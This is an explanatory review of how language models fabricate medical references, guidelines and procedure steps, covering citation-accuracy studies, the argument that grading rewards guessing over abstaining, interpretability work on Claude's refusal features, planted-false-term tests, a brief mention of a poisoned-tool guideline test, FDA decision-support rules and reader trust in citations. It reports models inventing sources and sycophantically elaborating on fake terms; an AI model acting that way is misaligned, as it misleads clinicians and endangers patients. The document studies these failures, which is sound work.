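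DeepSeek-V3's 8% is much lower than the 43.9% that Topaz and colleagues found for the closely related DeepSeek-V3.1. The versions differ, but much of the discrepancy probably comes from the task. A model asked for any ten papers on a topic can list the most famous ones, but filling a gap requires a paper that fits one particular sentence.

The topic also made a large difference. Together, the three models invented half of their references on multimodal neuromonitoring (monitoring an injured brain with several kinds of sensor at once), but only 6.7% on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage. Seifi and Seyfi explain the gap by noting that large, famous trials dominate research on blood pressure, whereas neuromonitoring has no large randomised trials and its terminology varies between hospitals. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and each model answered each topic only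 once.

Some of their own data fit this explanation poorly. The models invented 46.7% of the references on bleeding from a burst brain aneurysm and its complications, which is not an obscure subject. On dangerously raised pressure inside the skull, GPT-5.3 invented seven out of ten references and Grok-4 invented none, although the published literature was the same for both. A study of GPT-4o by Linardon and colleagues, which Naser summarises, fits the explanation better. The model invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less well-known disorders such as body dysmorphic disorder.

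Opening every DOI or PMID link would have exposed many of the 85 fabricated references that Seifi and Seyfi identified. Of these, 46 (54.1%) had no DOI or PMID, and 36 (42.4%) had one that was broken or led to something else. The remaining three (3.5%) are the doubtful cases whose identifiers reportedly resolved correctly. A reader who trusted any reference with an identifier would therefore have accepted 39 of the 85.

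How a study defines a hallucinated reference can affect these rates as much as the topic does. Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models in four fields and reported that 39.4% of the biomedical ones were hallucinated. He counted a reference as hallucinated if its title, authors and year together did not match any database record closely enough. But he judged that 58.3% of the flagged references across all four fields were probably real papers that narrowly missed the cut-off. Without them, his overall rate would fall from about 42% to about 17%.

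Naser also found that all ten models invented references more often when he asked for "recent and influential" work than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" work. He reports rates of 74.1% and 55.0%, respectively. Both are higher than his overall rate, which is impossible if the two categories cover all his references, so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size. The gap is a problem for medicine because readers often want the latest evidence.

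### When the reference is only a number

In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how the requested citation format affects the references that models give. They put 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5 under seven citation instructions. Five asked for an ordinary written reference in a standard style, one asked for a DOI and one asked for a PMID. They then tried to match each reference to a PubMed record. When they found a match, they used Med-V1, a small language model they had built for the purpose, to check whether the paper's title and abstract supported the claim.

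When the models cited papers by PMID, the ID number of a PubMed record, every number led to a real paper, as almost any number in the right range would. But 96.3% of GPT-4o's claims and 85.7% of GPT-5's had no support in the cited paper. For example, GPT-5 cited an article on imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about emollients, which are moisturisers for dry skin.

By contrast, 45% to 83% of ordinary written references matched a PubMed record, depending on the style, and roughly half of the claims with a matched reference lacked support. The format therefore partly determines the type of error. A model that has no particular paper to cite will produce a fabricated reference if it has to write out a title, and an unsupported citation if it has to write only a number. Counting only nonexistent papers would therefore show no errors for the PMID format.

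These percentages are rough because Med-V1 agreed with the expert labels only about 75% of the time on the dataset that supplied the questions, and it could not detect support that appeared only in a paper's full text. Missing that support would make every format look worse than it is, but it can't explain why PMIDs did so much worse than written references when Med-V1 judged both.

### Why the details go wrong

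The models mostly invented new references rather than copying fabrications already in print. Topaz and colleagues checked this using their 50 passages that had once carried a fabricated reference. The models' answers bore little resemblance to the printed fabrications. Title similarity averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

A better explanation is that a reference has a predictable form but much less predictable content, like the digits of the DOIs in Eysenbach's interview. A model can guess a journal, a year and a likely title from a trial's topic, but it can't infer the fourth author or the PubMed number that way. If it hasn't learned those details from the training text, it has to fill the space with something that looks right.

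The author lists in the 26-model test fit this account. Papers often refer to earlier work by its first author alone, so the first author's name probably appears near the topic in the training text much more often than the fourth author's. A longer author list also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each of six coauthors right, it would get all six right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

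A model that has learned a paper well tends to give the same reference each time, because one continuation is much more likely than the rest. If it hasn't learned the paper well, many names and titles are about equally likely, and it may pick different ones on each run. Naser found that references a model gave in only one of three identical runs matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, against 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. Asking again is therefore an easy first check, though about one in nine of the repeated references still did not match a real paper.

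### Facts seen once in training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect such errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. They compare writing true statements with the simpler job of recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods of the same kind. A language model can sort the pile by labelling a statement true if it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

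rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false ones) − δ

where δ (delta) measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text at that threshold. Basic training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions simply by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

For PMIDs, the fraction in brackets is close to zero, because each paper has one right number and tens of millions of wrong ones. A model that never learned the right number can't tell it from a wrong one, so it makes sorting errors about half the time. The formula doubles that rate, so nearly every PMID the model writes will be wrong. GPT-4o's result in the *Med-V1* experiment was close to that.

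Kalai and colleagues then use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many arbitrary facts a model will not have learned. These are facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts of that kind the text left out. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after this training.

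Fabricated references were one of the problems that prompted this line of work. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, Kalai and Vempala, opens with models citing articles that don't exist. But the argument fits some parts of a reference much better than others. A paper's coauthors and PMID are close to arbitrary facts with one right answer, while a request for "a paper on this topic" may have hundreds of right answers, or none. Many papers also appear in the training text more than once because others cite them, and the result about facts seen once does not explain why a model would get those wrong.

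How often a fact appears in the training text also can't explain why larger models do better, unless they were trained on more text. Small models may lack the capacity to store so many details. Kalai and colleagues treat this kind of weakness as a separate cause of error.

The argument also doesn't imply that invention is inevitable. They point out that a model that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Basic training rewards predicting ordinary text, which such a model would do badly. But developers then train models further, partly to stop them from confidently stating falsehoods, so we need another explanation for why the problem persists.

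### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

Suppose two models are each asked for the same 100 references and scored on how many they get right. Both can answer 60 correctly, and on the other 40 their best guess has a 20% chance of being right. One model abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets eight more right and scores 68, so it ranks higher despite giving 32 wrong references.

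A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction t confident, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each mistake. For a guess with probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 75% the penalty is three points. (They print two, but their formula gives three.) The model that guesses now scores 68 − 96 = −28, while the one that abstains still scores 60.

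The data on Claude show that abstaining isn't enough to guarantee a good score when fabrications are penalized. Under a rule that gives one point for a verifiable reference, nothing for a partial match or a refusal, and a penalty for a fabrication, Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Opus 4.6 only if the penalty exceeds about five points. At that penalty, both models have negative scores and would do worse than a model that declined every request. Abstaining improves a model's score when it declines requests it would otherwise have answered with a fabrication, and on these figures Opus 4.8 did not do that especially well.

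Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version of the argument about grading in *Nature*, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The argument is convincing about incentives and fits the finding that 24 of the 26 models almost never declined, but it doesn't prove that those incentives caused the behaviour. Seifi and Seyfi suggest a related cause, that developers train models on human ratings and people prefer answers that sound confident and complete. Developers can reward abstention in their own training however public tests are scored. Opus 4.6 declined 0.3% of requests and Opus 4.8, three months later, declined 52.1%, so developers can evidently change models' tendency to always answer.

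### Familiar names and unfamiliar papers

To abstain well, a model needs some internal signal that separates what it has learned from what it hasn't. Researchers have partly traced such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a famous person. One group of features, active by default in a chat, makes the model more likely to reply that it can't answer. Features for familiar people and subjects suppress this group, which lets the model answer.

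This usually works. When the researchers asked for a paper by a little-known scientist, the familiar-name features stayed inactive and the model declined to answer. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper of his. The researchers then weakened the familiarity features directly, which made the model decline the question about Karpathy. Activating those features for the little-known scientist made it invent an answer.

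If the same thing happens with medical topics, models should invent references most often when the subject is familiar but the particular paper is not. That might explain the many invented references on burst aneurysms, and why models so rarely declined in the 26-model test, where every passage contained familiar medical language. But this is conjecture, because the evidence comes from a few examples in one model, and some of the alterations had to be unusually strong to have any effect. The Karpathy paper was also real, so the error was a false attribution rather than a fabricated reference.

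None of these explanations predicts how often a given model will fabricate references. They also don't explain the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came from the same developer five months apart. The two models identified real papers equally often, but one got the authors right in 28.7% of those papers and the other in 78.7%. The difference may come from details of their training that Topaz and colleagues could not observe.

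## Invented guidelines, protocols and procedures

A doctor who reads that a trial found a drug effective still has to decide whether the result applies to her patient and whether other trials agree. If she reads that a guideline recommends the drug, she can assume a panel has already done that work, so an invented guideline replaces more of her judgement than an invented paper does. It also carries the authority of the body it names. A doctor in England may have to justify departing from NICE's advice, so she has a reason to follow a step credited to NICE even if she doubts the chatbot.

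Invented guidelines are also harder to catch than invented papers. A missing identifier is a warning sign for a paper, as Seifi and Seyfi found, but it means little for a guideline, because many real ones have none. No single database covers every recommendation from every national agency, specialist society and hospital. Valid guidelines can also differ between countries, so a doctor can't dismiss a recommendation just because she has never seen it.

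Some answers don't name the organization that issued the guideline. If a chatbot writes that "current guidelines recommend" a drug, the reader doesn't know which guideline to open and can't determine by searching whether the claim is true.

### Four cases and how to check them

The simplest case is a guideline that does not exist, such as the "2023 HPC guidelines" on high blood pressure in Kim and colleagues' taxonomy. To check it, a clinician would have to find out whether any organisation uses those initials and published anything on blood pressure that year. If she finds nothing, she can't be certain that the guideline is invented, but she has found no basis for the advice, which is reason enough not to act on it.

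An answer may instead credit a real body with a recommendation it never made, as in the earlier example of a Lyme disease guideline said to recommend tetracycline in pregnancy. Confirming that the guideline exists doesn't show that it contains the recommendation, and may falsely reassure the reader. The reader has to open the guideline, find the recommendation and check which patients it covers and how strong it is. Strength is easy to get wrong. If NICE tells doctors to "consider" a drug and a chatbot reports that they should "offer" it, the chatbot has turned a weak recommendation into a strong one, even though it named the right drug and issuing body.

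*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a test of whether models can spot this kind of tampering. The researchers wrote 500 emergency and hospital cases, each with a question that a real guideline answers. They gave each model an authentic guideline excerpt and an altered one, and asked which was more trustworthy. Recognising a false recommendation in this way is a different skill from not writing one.

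A model may also present a superseded version of a document as current. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on decision-support software on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Both versions have the same title, so a reference that gives only the issuer, title and month fits either one. The guidance is for software developers, but clinical guidelines go out of date in the same way.

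FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current version, describes its revision as a minor correction that deletes a reference to time-critical decisions. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review had noticed a leftover passage on that subject in the earlier version and suggested that it might be an oversight. A model trained on the earlier text could quote the deleted words accurately and still mislead the reader. To catch this, the reader needs to know the version's exact date and check the issuing body's website.

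The last case is an invented step in a real procedure, such as Kim and colleagues' example of putting disinfectant on the gallbladder before removing it. Looking up the operation's name won't expose the error, since the other steps may all be correct. A clinician has to check each step against a textbook or protocol, and an unfamiliar step might still be a local variation. A junior doctor who has never seen the operation may not notice the error.

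### Counting invented recommendations

Researchers can compare a chatbot's answers with a named guideline, as in the study of hip and knee arthritis mentioned earlier, but the agreement score doesn't show how many recommendations the chatbot invented. A recommendation that doesn't match the guideline might be invented, outdated, or current in another country. To find out which, someone has to search for another source for each one.

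*Artificial intelligence in medical and biological research*, a review of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, reports that studies of ChatGPT in clinical scenarios frequently found outdated or oversimplified content, some of which diverged from current guidelines. Outdated advice is a different failure from oversimplified advice, and neither is necessarily invented. None of these comparisons gives a rate for fabricated guidelines like the rates for fabricated references.

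The closest figures on invented steps come from a different task, writing up a doctor's consultation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tried 18 combinations of prompt and workflow on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and counted any unsupported sentence as a hallucination.

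They found 191 such sentences out of 12,999, or 1.47%. Of these, 82 were fabrications, which appeared mostly in the plan, the part of a note that sets out tests, treatment and follow-up. If the plan lists a test the doctor never ordered, a colleague reading it has no reason to suspect the error.

A rate of 1.47% works out at roughly two unsupported sentences for every five notes. The reviewers judged that 84 of the 191 hallucinations could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, which is nearly one for every five notes. The rate also differed greatly between workflows. When the model first had to break the transcript into separate facts, it produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in only 25 notes.

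The reviewers could be confident in these counts because the transcript recorded everything the doctor and patient said. Nobody has a complete record of the world's guidelines, so a similar count of invented recommendations would always include some that might appear in a real guideline.

### Planting a false term in the question

Researchers can test models with false details they invent themselves. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail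 instead of questioning it.

The models failed in 50% to 82% of cases. A short warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced the average failure rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six, improved from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, made no significant difference. That suggests the elaborations were the models' most likely replies, rather than unlucky choices among many possible ones.

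Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes one of the study's authors as saying that the warning cut errors "nearly in half". This overstates the fall from 66% to 44%, which is a reduction of one third. GPT-4o's errors fell by more than half.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025). According to a second-hand report on OwnYourAI, a vendor's website, GPT-5 elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of cases without a warning and 7.67% with one. If these figures are right, GPT-5 made this error more often than GPT-4o by default, but the warning reduced its errors much more.

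The warning may also make models doubt real but rare tests, which this design can't measure. Every case contained an invention, so a model could do well by doubting everything. Suppose that one question in 1,000 contains an invented term and that the warning makes the model doubt a real test in 1% of questions (both figures are guesses). At the average improvement of 22 percentage points, the warning would prevent one elaboration in about 4,500 questions and cause about 45 false alarms. A hospital would need to test the warning on ordinary cases before adopting it.

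Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, built a much larger test with a wider range of traps. Starting from Kim and colleagues' taxonomy, they made separate categories for invented medical entities such as drugs and tests, invented steps in a procedure, nonexistent sources and outdated advice. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert traps into realistic medical conversations, write misleading questions about published case reports, and write about four criteria for a good reply to each of the 4,695 test items. Sixty physicians reviewed the items, and another model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the replies.

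Failure rates ranged from 29.1% of the criteria for Claude Sonnet 4 to 59.0% for Qwen3. The type of task mattered a lot, with Claude failing 16.5% of the criteria in the conversations but 34.6% in the case reports, where Gemini did slightly better. Invented entities and nonexistent sources were among the traps that models most consistently fell for in the conversations. All six models date from the first half of 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

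The rates also count failures other than invention. In one item, the model is told about a 45-year-old man with blood in his urine and a history of cancer, and asked what his "CRHI" would be and how it should guide treatment. No such index exists. To meet all three criteria, a reply has to reject the index, avoid making up values for it and discuss the patient's kidney function. A model that said the index was unknown but left out kidney function would fail one criterion and get a hallucination rate of 33%. Lu and colleagues classify this item under nonexistent sources, although an index is not a source.

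In some of the benchmark's conversations, the trap is simply bad advice. For example, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, an earlier reply blames stress, and the user asks how best to rest. A model that goes along with this instead of urging medical care fails and makes a serious error, but it hasn't invented anything. The benchmark also provides little evidence about superseded guidelines, because only 96 items test outdated knowledge. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 were both tested, but Gemini also wrote the traps, and DeepSeek-R1 marked the replies, including its own.

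### Accepting an invention and making one up

A model that explains "serum neurostatin" and a model that cites a nonexistent guideline both give confident detail about something that isn't real. In both cases, a better reply would be that the model doesn't recognise the thing or can't identify a source. But in the planted cases the user supplies the invention and the model elaborates on it, whereas Eysenbach asked ChatGPT an honest question and ChatGPT invented the paper itself. The 66% average therefore doesn't show how often a model would make up a test on its own.

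The causes may also differ. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a study in which models usually failed to challenge illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to do so. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to be too helpful and agreeable. Sycophancy explains why a model might accept a user's false premise, but it is a less natural explanation for an invented coauthor or guideline date, where the user has proposed nothing to agree with and the model probably never learned the right answer.

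Warning a model that the user's text might be wrong may do little to stop it from inventing guidelines or sources itself. The warning gives the model something specific to doubt when the text contains a false term, but an honest question about the best treatment contains none. The nearest equivalent for such a question is an instruction not to fabricate. Seifi and Seyfi's prompt included one, and the models still invented references.

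Some failures involve both a false premise in the question and invention by the model. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini made up diagnoses in 18% of cases when the supporting images were missing. The questions contained a kind of false premise because they relied on images the models never received, but the models supplied the diagnoses themselves, drawing on assumptions about the patient's demographic group.

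A term invented by one chatbot can also lead another to fabricate an explanation. A chatbot might invent a risk index, a doctor might copy it into a patient's notes, and a colleague might then ask a different chatbot what the index means. The index would then work like the planted terms in the study by Omar and colleagues, which the six models tested explained about two times in three. If the second chatbot did the same, the colleague would have two apparently independent sources for an index that does not exist.

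### The US rule on reviewable advice

US law already attaches consequences to whether a doctor can check the basis of a computer's advice. The FDA regulates medical devices, and software that supports diagnosis or treatment can count as one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
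2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions by giving recommendations.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its non-binding guidance of 29 January 2026. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations and what data it relies on. It also recommends that they identify the sources, for example "clinical practice guidelines with the date or version", and make them available to the user.

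In one of the FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure can be exempt from regulation as a device if it clearly identifies the guidelines it follows and shows how the patient fits their criteria. In another, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, but it withholds the full reports of those studies and doesn't identify the ones that best match the patient, so the FDA would regulate it as a device.

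An invented guideline seems to fail for the same reason as the depression software. If a doctor must be able to read the studies behind a recommendation, she must also be able to read the guideline behind it, which is impossible if the guideline doesn't exist. An invented guideline may also fail the second criterion, because the FDA interprets it as covering guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and information similarly verified as accurate, which rules out a guideline the software made up.

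A developer could reply that the legal test is what the software is intended to do. If the developer intends every recommendation to come with a source that doctors can check, one invented guideline among 1,000 sound answers doesn't obviously change that intention. The developer could also argue that the safeguard has worked when a doctor searches for the guideline and finds nothing, because the doctor has reviewed the basis for the advice and learned that it is missing.

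The reply is reasonable for a rare error, but much less convincing if the developer's own tests show that one source in ten is invented, because the developer then knows that many of the references can't support a review. The reply also assumes that the doctor searches. A doctor who trusts a NICE guideline without opening it believes she is relying on NICE's panel, but if NICE never issued the guideline, she is relying entirely on the software, which the fourth criterion is supposed to prevent.

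The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support mentions AI as one way of producing recommendations but does not discuss generative AI or invented sources. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), a trade group's analysis, interprets the guidance as applying the same test to generative AI as to statistical models and rule-based software. That reading is plausible because the criteria concern what the software does and what the user can review, regardless of the underlying technology.

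The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. An invented guideline makes this review longer, because a doctor can stop searching for a real guideline when she finds it but has to keep searching for an invented one until she gives up. She may run out of time before establishing that the guideline doesn't exist, even if she would have had time to read a real one.

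Showing the date or version, as the FDA recommends, would help doctors notice a superseded guideline. It would do less to expose an invented one, because a model can make up a date as easily as a title. Before the software shows a guideline's recommendation to a doctor, the developer would have to confirm that the guideline exists and contains that recommendation.

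## Why readers believe invented references

An invented paper or guideline affects a patient's care only if somebody believes it is real. Readers have several reasons to believe this, most of which made sense when people wrote every reference themselves. Researchers have begun to measure how much citations raise trust in AI answers, though the main experiments tested the public rather than doctors or patients.

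### Being able to check

Many readers find it reassuring that they could check a citation, so they don't check it. One explanation, suggested by the philosopher Annette Baier's work, is that people monitor someone less when they trust him. A customer who trusts her mechanic doesn't stand over him while he repairs the car. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to chatbots. They predicted that people would trust an answer more if they could check it, and that those who did check would be less trusting.

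In March 2024, researchers tested how citations affect trust in ChatGPT's answers, using 303 people recruited online. Each participant typed ten questions of their choice into the researchers' website, which passed them to ChatGPT and cut the answers to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address only when participants hovered over it. For some participants, the address led to a page that Google had found for that answer. For others, it came from a different person's question, so the page was real but irrelevant. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

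The average rating was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the gap between one and five could easily be chance. Participants looked at the citation's address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), so they rated most of these answers knowing only that a citation was there.

That fits the idea that people value the chance to check even if they don't take it. It fits equally well with what psychologists call social proof, people's tendency to accept things that others seem to endorse, because a citation looks like an endorsement from whoever wrote the source. Ding and colleagues draw on both ideas, but their experiment can't separate them because every citation offered both a chance to check and an apparent endorsement.

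### What a citation used to cost

Before language models, an author who wanted to cite a trial had to find it, or at least copy the reference from someone who had. Inventing a reference was possible, but it took deliberate dishonesty and could end a career. Readers could therefore infer from a reference, even without opening the paper, that the author had probably come across some evidence. A language model can write a reference for any claim as easily as it writes the claim.

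As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model makes 1,000 medical claims and 700 of them are right. In the first row of the table, right claims are four times as likely to carry a citation as wrong ones. In the second row, right and wrong claims are equally likely to carry one.

| How the model cites | Right claims with a citation | Wrong claims with a citation | Cited claims that are right |
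|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims four times as often | 560 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 90% |
| Right and wrong claims equally often | 560 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 70% |

The earlier odds formula gives the same answers. A reader who applies the old ratio of four to the second model is therefore 20 percentage points too confident. She expects about 77 of its 800 cited claims to be wrong, but 240 are.

A real model probably falls somewhere between the two rows. It is more likely to know both the right treatment and a real paper when the subject is well known, so its citations may still be weak evidence that the treatment is right. Readers mistakenly assume that these citations are as strong evidence as a human author's.

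The largest experiment on the subject, reported in Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), suggests that many people give answers credit for having references, whatever the quality of those references. Li and Aral recruited 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers that Google's AI search feature had produced for nine questions, on subjects from gun control to how often adults need vaccines. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

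References raised this average by 0.091 points and raised willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121. These effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Coloured highlighting that marked uncertain statements had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.157 points.

For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral also randomly varied whether participants saw the original references or a version with one replaced by a broken, invalid or invented reference. The replacement made no significant difference to trust. They attribute the effect of references to a "veneer of rigor".

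If people are applying an outdated ratio, references should raise trust less among those who know more about language models. Some of Li and Aral's results fit this explanation, since references raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who did not work in technology. But how often someone used generative AI made no significant difference. The explanation doesn't easily account for that, because frequent users have had the most chances to come across a bad reference. Their discussion lists less experienced users among the more susceptible, but their results don't support this.

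The experiment is weaker evidence about medicine than its size suggests. References had no significant effect on the two questions closest to health, which were about universal healthcare and vaccine schedules. However, an effect of 0.091 could easily go undetected on a single question, since each question supplied only a ninth of the data. The vaccine question also had no version with valid references for comparison, because the references that Google's system originally supplied were hallucinated. Only 9% of participants were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults, so the sample underrepresents the people who need the most medical care.

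### Details and familiar names

Two invented claims might differ only in detail. One is that a trial found amoxicillin safe in pregnancy. The other is that a 2019 trial of 412 women at three hospitals in Lyon found the same. The second can't be more likely to be true, since each added detail could be wrong, but many people would find it more convincing. Psychologists call a closely related mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that also covers it.

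Specific details can make an invented reference believable. A human writer who knows how many women took part in a trial has probably read the paper, or at least seen the abstract, but a language model can produce a figure such as "412 women" whether or not there was a trial.

The trust experiments don't test the effect of detail. Ding and colleagues' participants saw only a number, or a web address if they hovered over it. Seifi and Seyfi describe many of the fabricated references in their study as structurally complete, with plausible author names, recognisable journals, and volume and page numbers that made sense together. They conclude that readers could not distinguish these from real references without searching databases. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it, because their two specialists looked up every reference. The study therefore doesn't show how often specialists would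 have been fooled without looking references up, or how many would have noticed a missing identifier.

Familiar names in an invented reference may persuade experts most. A neurologist who sees a leading researcher in her field cited in the journal where he usually publishes finds what she would expect. A layperson recognises neither the researcher nor the journal, so is less reassured by their names.

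Some evidence suggests that readers of medical material judge sources this way. Maggio, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Reader engagement with medical content on Wikipedia*, compared 34,324 medical pages with the rest of English Wikipedia over about a month in 2019. Visitors to the medical pages hovered over references, which brings up the full details, 69% more often per page view than visitors to other pages, but clicked links leading out of Wikipedia 36% less often.

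Maggio and colleagues suggest that some of these visitors had medical training and could judge a source from its reference alone. A trained reader can infer a good deal from the journal, the date and the words "systematic review". This is a guess, because nobody knows who the visitors were, but judging sources this way is sensible if the references are real. If a model invented the reference, the reader is judging the paper by a journal that never published it.

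Expertise helps readers spot invented references. A specialist may know every large trial in her subject and be surprised by an unfamiliar one from 2019. Her knowledge protects her less against invented small studies, which are too numerous for anyone to track, and against invented references outside her specialty. It is hard to say how much expertise helps overall. About 9% of Li and Aral's participants worked in healthcare, but the comparison they discuss is between technology workers and everyone else.

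### The time it takes to check

Checking references takes time that doctors often lack. If searching for one title takes two minutes (another invented figure), checking an answer with ten references takes 20 minutes, which is longer than many appointments. Seifi and Seyfi argue that the risk is greatest in intensive care, where decisions are urgent and a wrong one can do serious harm.

People with no patient waiting rarely open sources either, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* has the best recent figures, from the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. Of the 68,879 Google searches in the data, 12,593 produced an AI summary. Most of these summaries cited at least three sources, but people clicked on a link in the summary in only 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

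They also clicked on ordinary search results less often, in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without. These comparisons don't prove that the summaries caused the differences, since Google shows summaries more often for full questions, which may need less further reading.

Pew Research Center had to rerun the searches in April to see what people had probably been shown, and it recorded at most three sources for each summary, so it will have missed some clicks. Its figures also cover searches of every kind, and people may be more careful about a drug than about a recipe. But health searches often produce these summaries. When Li and Aral ran a sample of real searches through Google in late 2024, 51% of those about health returned an AI answer.

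Readers were reluctant to open sources even before chatbots. Piccardi (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, found that about one page view in 300 led to a click on a reference, with rates of 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile. Clicks were more common on short and low-quality pages, which suggests that people often open a source to find something the article lacks rather than to verify what it says. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on how people read Wikipedia, reports that words such as "obituary", "married" and "daughter" near a reference strongly predict a click. Those clicks seem to come from curiosity about people's families, which is a different motive from checking medical evidence.

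For a long time, it was also reasonable not to check whether a source existed. A doctor who looked up 100 references in medical journals would have found some with the wrong year and some that didn't support the claim, but hardly any that were made up, so she would have learned that checking whether they existed was a waste of time.

Clinicians say they check more than these figures suggest. In late 2024, Kim and colleagues surveyed 75 people, mostly medical researchers, physicians and data scientists. When asked how they deal with hallucinations, 51 said they compare the output with outside sources, which the paper gives as 85% of those who answered. But they could answer only about hallucinations they had noticed, which leaves out any invented references they believed. The survey also included only 23 physicians and relied on self-reports, so it doesn't show how often a doctor looks up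 a reference that seems fine.

### Whether invented references persuade more than real ones

The experiments suggest that citations raise readers' trust even when something is wrong with the references. Some people worry that fabricated references are especially persuasive, but the experiments give no evidence that an invented citation raises trust more than a real one would.

Li and Aral found no significant difference between the original and altered references. In Ding and colleagues' main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and irrelevant ones by only 0.13 (0.394 minus 0.268). They write in their abstract that trust rose even with irrelevant citations, but they don't report a test of whether that 0.13 differs from zero across all the answers. With 87 people in the group, the increase could well be due to chance.

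The gap in ratings between answers with relevant and irrelevant citations is hard to explain. Both kinds of citation looked like a number in brackets until participants hovered over them, which they did on about one answer in ten. To produce the whole gap, seeing an irrelevant address would have had to lower an answer's rating by about 2.7 points (0.268 ÷ 0.098). But the answers whose irrelevant citations participants checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below what the analysis implies for answers with relevant citations. Much of the gap probably comes from chance differences between the 87 people who got irrelevant citations and the 110 who got relevant ones. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes such differences look more certain than they are.

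A better argument for the stronger claim is that a model can compose a reference to fit the sentence it supports. In the earlier example of Lyme disease in pregnancy, a doctor who searches for evidence on a drug may find a handful of case reports and a trial that excluded pregnant women. The invented 2019 trial fits her question exactly, so anyone choosing by title alone would prefer it to the real evidence.

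Neither experiment measured this. Li and Aral replaced one reference among several, and Ding and colleagues' irrelevant citations were real pages about something else, so they fitted the claims worse than a genuine source would. Anil and colleagues' review of chatbots for patients doesn't address it either, because every study in it assessed the accuracy of the answers.

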